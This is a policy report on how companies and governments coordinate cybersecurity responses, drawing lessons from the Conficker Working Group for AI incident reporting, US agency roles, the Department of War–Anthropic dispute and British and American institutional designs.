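Competing companies ran a much larger joint response in 2009 against a worm called Conficker. The Department of Homeland Security later paid for a review, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), based on interviews with 15 members. The interviewees and other leading members also commented on the draft, so the review is closer to a self-assessment than an independent audit.

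The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. On one monitoring network, attempted infections rose overnight from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000. The worm eventually infected millions of computers, including some in the British, French and German armed forces.

Every day, the infected machines all calculated the same new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact each one for instructions. The worm's author could calculate the list too, and needed to register only one name to send instructions to every machine online. But researchers who had reverse-engineered the worm could work out the lists in advance and register the names first.

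A few of them began doing this by hand, sometimes with their own money. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how the firm Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day when it asked ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, for help on 28 January 2009. ICANN agreed to waive its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. The following week, a conference in Atlanta happened to bring together ICANN, the FBI, Microsoft, security researchers and the registries, the companies that control endings such as .com, .org and .biz. The registries agreed to block each day's names, and China's registry also joined, more readily than the members had expected.

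Competing antivirus companies also helped. The group pointed the blocked names at its own servers, so that infected machines contacted them instead of the author. It kept the data at Georgia Tech, a university the companies accepted as neutral. By 12 February it had secured every name for the next ten days.

Conficker's author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over about 110 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. ICANN and the group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national registries to help. Some wanted a court order before they would block a name, and one accused ICANN of threatening it, but the great majority cooperated. The group occasionally shut down legitimate websites by mistake but restored them promptly.

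A missed name was most dangerous with the older versions, because every infected machine tried the whole list. Each machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so about 1 per cent of those machines would try a given missed name in a day. If the author had got one name past the group every day for 30 days, and the machines chose at random, about 26 per cent of them would have made contact. This may help explain why many members thought blocking the older versions mattered more.

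The group missed two or three names in March (the review gives both figures), mainly through human error. In all, nearly a million machines moved to the new version. 1 April passed without incident, but a week later the author bypassed the blocked names through direct connections between infected machines and installed fake security software on some of them. By the time of the review, the author had done nothing more with the worm.

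All but one of the people interviewed called the group a full or qualified success at slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. That judgement is hard to test, because nobody knows whether the worm's author was planning one. The group more clearly failed to clean up infected computers. At least five million were still infected, and members called the cleanup an "absolute failure". A security company can charge one internet provider for cleaning its customers' machines, but nobody pays to clean up the whole internet. The group also did not identify the worm's author, though members considered doing so a job for the police.

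The US government did little as an institution. One member described its part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", and most who discussed the matter said the group gave officials information and got none back. Piscitello, however, credits the FBI, the Secret Service and the Defense Department with analysing the worm early on. The government also funded some of the most useful technical research. Members disagreed about whether they had wanted it to do more.

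AI developers could copy several of the group's methods. Members recommended a neutral place for shared data, an official route for alerting the government and two or three paid staff to track the work, since the volunteers became exhausted. Managing the group's size was harder. It needed new members to block more domain names, but once 300 people were on its mailing list, some suspected that the malware's author was reading it. Developers that share their methods for catching hackers will also have to choose between including more people and keeping those methods secret. They have less control than the registries did, because they cannot block someone who runs a downloaded model.

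### Learning from incidents

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4Shell, was the closest thing American cybersecurity had to an air-crash investigator. In 2024 it concluded that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read US officials' email. It never finished investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members during that investigation, in January 2025, along with the members of its other advisory committees, saying it wanted to end the misuse of resources.

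The Board could not compel companies to give evidence, and some members worked for technology and security firms that might compete with those under review. But it publicly criticised a powerful company in its report on Microsoft. An independent panel could do similar work on AI incidents. For example, it could examine the flaw that led to the June 2026 export controls, for which the public still relies largely on Anthropic's own account.

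Companies have also tried to coordinate across industries. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and other large companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. It grew out of a working group for the energy, finance and telecommunications industries. Michele Guido, its executive director, says existing plans deal with each industry separately. If a hurricane and a cyberattack struck one region together, the banks would need power and telephone lines, while the power and telephone companies would need each other. The Alliance wants to map these dependencies and agree beforehand who makes the main decisions.

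In July 2026 the Alliance and Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, began approaching more than 40 companies about working together on cybersecurity, including the risks and uses of AI. The Alliance had announced no results when Reuters reported on the effort. The effort may also duplicate the work of a similar body, the Center for Cross-Sector Coordination, which started in April. The security chief of the health industry's ISAC has warned that bypassing the existing centres could confuse operators.

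Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive that industry alliances might move faster than the government but lack its access to intelligence and the antitrust protection that companies once had. In 2025 the Trump administration abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let companies and officials meet privately without antitrust worries. CISA announced a new body, ANCHOR-CI, on 1 July 2026, according to the American Hospital Association. It is meant to give advice and share good practice, so it does not obviously replace the Review Board's investigations.

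*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where analysts would combine information that different organisations hold separately. Hersman compares the June dispute over Fable 5 to a "pickup game" because officials and Anthropic did not share the same facts and so made up the rules as they went. The next crisis may involve biology instead of hacking. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and officials have some practice at discussing them. Attempts to misuse AI for biological weapons are rare, much of what governments know about them is highly classified, and no established channel exists for sharing it with developers.

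Such a centre might have helped during the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic could see the attackers' accounts and instructions, and an intelligence agency might have recognised the group from earlier attacks or known which organisations it usually pursued. Analysts with both kinds of information could have warned likely targets sooner. However, sharing information requires trust, which Hersman admits is running low. Developers can already talk to the Frontier Model Forum, CISA and the NSA's AI Security Center, and the task force is building its own reporting system. Another office would help only if it replaced some of these conversations and developers knew that officials could not use a shared warning to justify the next export control.

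### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

When reporting is voluntary, officials can infer very little from a company's silence. Suppose two of ten AI developers report a break-in one year. The other eight may have been safe, or they may have kept quiet to protect their reputations. Voluntary reporting also left the Cyber Safety Review Board unsure how much damage Log4Shell had done. Officials can infer more from silence when the law requires reporting and penalises companies that fail to report, although a company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed, and a careless one may choose not to look for intrusions.

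A drawback of mandatory reporting is that companies may disclose only what the law demands. California requires developers to give the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement", and to say whether it involved their internal use of a model. Anthropic's voluntary account of the espionage campaign is 13 pages long and explains how the attackers worked, which is much more useful to other defenders. A strict deadline also takes time from the people trying to remove the intruder, and fear of penalties may lead a company to let its lawyers write the report.

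These objections apply mainly to long reports and vague definitions. A developer can say within three days that someone has probably stolen a model's weights, or that its model has attacked another company, without explaining how it happened. It makes sense to require short notices of a few such events, to let a single notice serve every agency that needs it, and to leave fuller accounts and near misses to voluntary reporting. American aviation has worked similarly for decades. Airlines must report accidents, while pilots can describe their own mistakes confidentially to NASA and usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional.

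Legal protection would make both kinds of report more candid. CIRCIA exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests and bars regulators from basing enforcement on their contents. A company could still face penalties for poor security if investigators proved it from other evidence. Without similar protection for AI incidents, the companies with the most to disclose would take the greatest legal risk by reporting.

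## Which agencies lead, and their capacity

Neither of the US president's June 2026 directives, Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11, puts one agency in charge of AI security. CISA defends civilian networks, the FBI investigates intrusions, the NSA's AI Security Center helps developers keep foreign spies out, and the AI task force is building its own reporting channel. An AI developer that decides to report a break-in therefore has to choose whom to contact.

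### Who does what in Washington

The first four rows below follow the text of the order in the Federal Register. The last row is based on the Congressional Research Service's description of NSPM-11.

| Task | Who leads | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Defending civilian federal networks and helping local operators get security tools | CISA | White House budget office, national security adviser, national cyber director |
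| Running the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA |
| Writing the secret hacking test and the early-access framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA together | National cyber director, president's science adviser, NIST |
| Deciding which models count as covered frontier models | NSA's director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA |
| Helping developers protect models and data centres | Departments of War and Energy, director of national intelligence, NSA | Science adviser |

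Some of the overlap is useful, since the NSA knows how foreign hackers work and CISA knows which water companies need a warning. But a developer with a strong new model may have to deal with both the NSA, over the secret test, and CAISI, under a separate agreement. The two agencies' cooperation on evaluations may spare developers some repetition. A bank that finds a flaw in somebody else's software can report it to either Gold Eagle, which the Treasury leads, or CISA's older disclosure programme.

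The Energy Department has no task under the order but several under the memorandum, including work on high-security computing centres and a "test range" for national security uses of AI. Its national laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. Horizon thinks some model testing could plausibly move to the laboratories if CAISI's role shrinks.

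The national cyber director advises the president and tries to keep the agencies' work consistent. The director's office reportedly drafted much of the order, but it had only a few dozen staff in June. Sean Cairncross left the post in November, according to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026). Trump plans to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. Jay Clayton, who also runs the intelligence community and the AI task force, is acting director until the Senate confirms a successor.

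### Why the Treasury's role grew

The Treasury has long overseen the security of banks, but it had little to do with AI policy before 2026, when it became involved because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Before the model's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about security. Bessent called the model's abilities a "step function change". Horizon reports that he also pressed for faster action on infrastructure well beyond finance.

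One practical argument for this wider role is that banks run on the same software libraries, cloud services and power lines as everybody else, so the Treasury cannot protect them by working with banks alone. Large banks also have skilled security teams and a well-established information-sharing centre. But these points show only that the Treasury should take part, and CISA already had the job of working across industries.

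The Treasury's capacity for the work is also uncertain. In June Horizon found little public information about which Treasury offices would do it. Candidates include the office that already shares threat information with financial firms and the AI Transformation Office, created in 2025, which deals mostly with the Treasury's own use of AI. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Much of the department's role seems to rest on Bessent's personal interest, so that role could fade quickly under a successor.

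### The AI task force

Clayton chairs the task force. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune. The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

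Under the charter it adopted in October, the task force has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

It has also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses of AI, and the control of models. Sacks co-chairs the council, whose members include Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. They know the industry well but also have a great deal of money in it. Outside reviewers would make the study's conclusions easier to trust.

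Beyond its warnings about late incident reports, the task force has produced little in public. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) mentions progress on national reporting standards. Stan reports that Clayton was also going to run a working group with Cairncross on the safety commitments that AI companies signed in September. Now that Cairncross has left, Clayton holds both posts that were to lead the group.

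CISA was missing from the task force from the start, as Geller (2026) noted the day after the announcement in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. One of the task force's jobs is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, which is much of what CISA does. In Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), experts warned that the group could struggle to work with those operators without the agency.

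The White House does not seem to have explained the omission. When its spokeswoman Liz Huston told Sabin in November that the administration was taking "a whole-of-government approach", she was answering questions about the turnover of cyber officials. Defenders of the task force could fairly argue that CISA need not be in the leadership, because a small group close to the president can settle disputes between agencies and CISA still has its duties under the executive order. But it is unclear how the task force will reach thousands of hospitals and utilities without CISA, whose regional staff already know them.

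### CISA's losses and its hiring

CISA had about 3,400 staff when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and has since lost roughly a third of them. The administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and Congress cut about $300 million, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). The White House has proposed about $2.49 billion for fiscal 2027, $386 million (13 per cent) less than in 2025.

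In late August CISA ended six types of free security assessment that its regional staff had offered operators. The agency said it was removing redundant services, but it was also short of staff. A large bank can pay a private firm for such an assessment, but a small water utility may not be able to. James Lewis, a longtime cyber policy specialist, told McKay about small utilities where one of a dozen employees "does cybersecurity in his spare time".

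Since June, CISA has issued a demanding new patching directive, published international guidance and introduced a better incident form, so Lewis's view that the agency no longer functions goes too far. But these are mostly documents, and a small team can write a directive much more easily than it can help hundreds of utilities follow one.

CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director since January 2025, and by June 2026 it was on its third acting director. Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio, is the chief security officer of the software company Palantir. At a hearing on 19 November, LoSapio avoided questions about the agency's budget and staffing, according to *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026). Senators from both parties oppose the nomination, but CISA says LoSapio has the technical expertise and leadership the job needs.

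The acting director, Nick Andersen, says about 400 candidates are going through hiring or security clearance and that CISA plans at least 600 more hires. If they all joined and nobody else left, the agency would be nearly back to its old size, though many of the recruits would be new to the work. The process is slow. *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that CISA was preparing to hire hundreds of people. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told McKay that the recovery was "not durable", because the White House was proposing deeper cuts while CISA hired.

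The executive order gave the Office of Personnel Management 60 days to expand cybersecurity hiring through Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into government for limited periods, but set no target for the number of hires. Johnivan, in *Trump’s New Tech Force to Consist of ‘Elite Corps of Engineers’*, put the expected pay at $150,000 to $200,000 a year. At that pay, 20 specialists would cost $3 million to $4 million a year in salaries, which is little for a department the size of the Treasury. Temporary experts could help quickly with testing models or sorting software flaws, but they may leave just as operators are getting to know them.

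### Private meetings between companies and officials

Until March 2025, companies and officials could plan together through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2006. The council's main value was its exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires an agency seeking collective advice from an outside group to announce the meeting at least 15 days ahead, open it to the public and make the records available. Another law lets the homeland security secretary exempt committees from these rules.

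Officials might want ten power companies and two AI developers to recommend how to protect a control system that a new model can break into. If the group met in public, attackers would learn which system to target. The council allowed such groups to meet privately at short notice. Antitrust law still applied under the exemption, but competitors felt safer talking at a meeting that officials had called and attended.

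Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025. Officials could still call companies one at a time, or hold meetings to exchange facts without asking for the group's advice. The 2015 information-sharing act also still covered threat indicators while it was in force. It was hard for company lawyers to tell when an exchange of facts had become collective advice.

CISA announced the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026, nearly 16 months later. By then the government had faced the release of Mythos and the dispute over Fable 5. Before speaking freely in the new body, a company should check whether the body's charter includes the same exemption and whether AI developers can join. The old council worked through the recognised infrastructure sectors, and AI developers have no sector of their own.

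### The dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic

Legal protection is of little use if companies do not trust the officials they meet. In July 2025 Anthropic won a military agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the War Department demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its Claude models, and Anthropic refused to give up the two exceptions. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. War Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can keep military contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

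The department argued that elected leaders and military commanders, acting within the law, should decide how to use the tools they buy. A supplier with a veto might withdraw a tool during an operation. Officials also said the law already restricted surveillance of Americans and that they had no plans to break it.

Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to choose targets alone. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can take scattered data that the government may legally buy and combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. In its view, the label was meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage, and the government was using it to punish a disagreement.

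Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's instruction and the label, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for stating its views. The department had issued a related label under a different law, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that label while it considered the case.

The department's argument is a good reason to buy from another developer but a weaker reason for the label, because a company that states its limits openly before signing is not behaving like a saboteur. ARI cites a Washington Post article of 4 March that described Claude as central to the American campaign in Iran, so the military was apparently still relying on it days after Trump's instruction. Using the label in a contract dispute also makes it less useful as a warning, because a hospital that sees it on another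 supplier may wonder whether the product is dangerous or the company only had a dispute with an official.

Other parts of the government continued to cooperate with Anthropic on security. Wiles and Bessent met the company to discuss how to respond to Mythos, CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, and Anthropic gave the government its cryptography results in November before publishing them. It is less clear how well Anthropic works with the NSA, which is part of the Department of War and does not have to disclose which developers it helps.

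Divided leadership probably helped here, because Anthropic could deal with the Treasury and the Commerce Department while it fought the Department of War in court. But good relations with one agency did not protect it from another, as the June export controls showed.

### Three designs and whom a firm would call

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the president to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with one lead agency. Britain has a central cyber agency, the NCSC, and a separate institute, AISI, that tests models. The table shows whom a firm would probably call under each arrangement.

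| What has happened | United States today | ARI's proposal | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder is in the firm's network | CISA and the FBI, and perhaps a regulator, the NSA or the AI task force | CISA, which would bring in the others | NCSC, and a regulator if the firm has a duty to report |
| A model finds a flaw in another company's software | The software's maker, with Gold Eagle or CERT/CC to help | The same | The software's maker |
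| The firm has trained a model that is very good at hacking | NSA and CAISI | CISA as the main contact, with the NSA still deciding whether the order covers the model | AISI |
| Foreign spies are approaching its staff | FBI or the NSA's AI Security Center | CISA or the FBI | The National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5 |

ARI assesses AI using a four-part test that CISA proposed for new sectors. To qualify, a sector's parts must serve a common function, and their failure must seriously harm the country. Existing arrangements must also manage sector-wide risks poorly, and formal coordination must bring a real benefit. ARI's sector would include models, AI data centres, specialised chips and the services that deliver models to customers.

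The test is hardest to meet on existing arrangements, because AI developers and data centres already fall partly under other sectors. ARI argues that these arrangements were not built for threats such as poisoned training data, or for thousands of products that depend on a handful of models. That is a good reason for AI to have its own specialists, though a dedicated team inside an existing sector could provide much of the same benefit.

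In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, says CISA is the best choice to lead. It already manages eight sectors and has authority to coordinate with other departments. Designating AI as a sector could also give firms access to free incident response, security software and specially prepared threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects that naming a lead would start a turf war, since the Commerce Department and the Treasury have been more prominent on AI under Trump.

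A single lead would simplify communication. Six agencies that all have to keep each other informed have 15 links between them, and a message can get lost in any of them. If one agency leads and the other five deal only with it, there are five links. But every link then depends on the lead, and CISA has recently cut some of the free services that would make the new status valuable. ARI also wants Congress to build up the government's capacity to coordinate and share threat information. Without that capacity, firms might wait a long time for help even if they knew which agency to call.

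Britain set up the NCSC in 2016 by combining parts of several bodies, partly so that organisations would have one place to go for help. It is part of GCHQ, so its staff can draw on secret intelligence. It cannot fine anyone, which makes it easier for companies to admit mistakes to it. The NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Those figures show a heavy workload but don't measure how well the NCSC handled the incidents, and nobody has compared how well the British and American systems handle attacks on AI.

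Because AISI is separate from the NCSC, developers can submit a model for testing without handing it to an intelligence agency. The boundary between the two bodies is less clear when a model causes a cyber incident, as happened during AISI's tests in July 2026. A victim would naturally have called the NCSC, but AISI had the best information about what the models had done.

If the United States copied the NCSC closely, it would move much of CISA's work into the NSA. American companies would get intelligence faster, but many would hesitate to report their weaknesses to an agency that also breaks into computers. Britain's AISI is easier to copy, because CAISI already does similar work and mainly needs a firm legal basis and more staff.

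An American firm with an intruder in its network already has a good reason to call CISA first, because the 2015 act would not protect it from lawsuits if it started with the NSA or CAISI. Without reorganising any agencies, the government could have CISA pass each report to the other agencies the same day and give the firm one named contact. CISA would need trained staff on duty at all hours to do this reliably.
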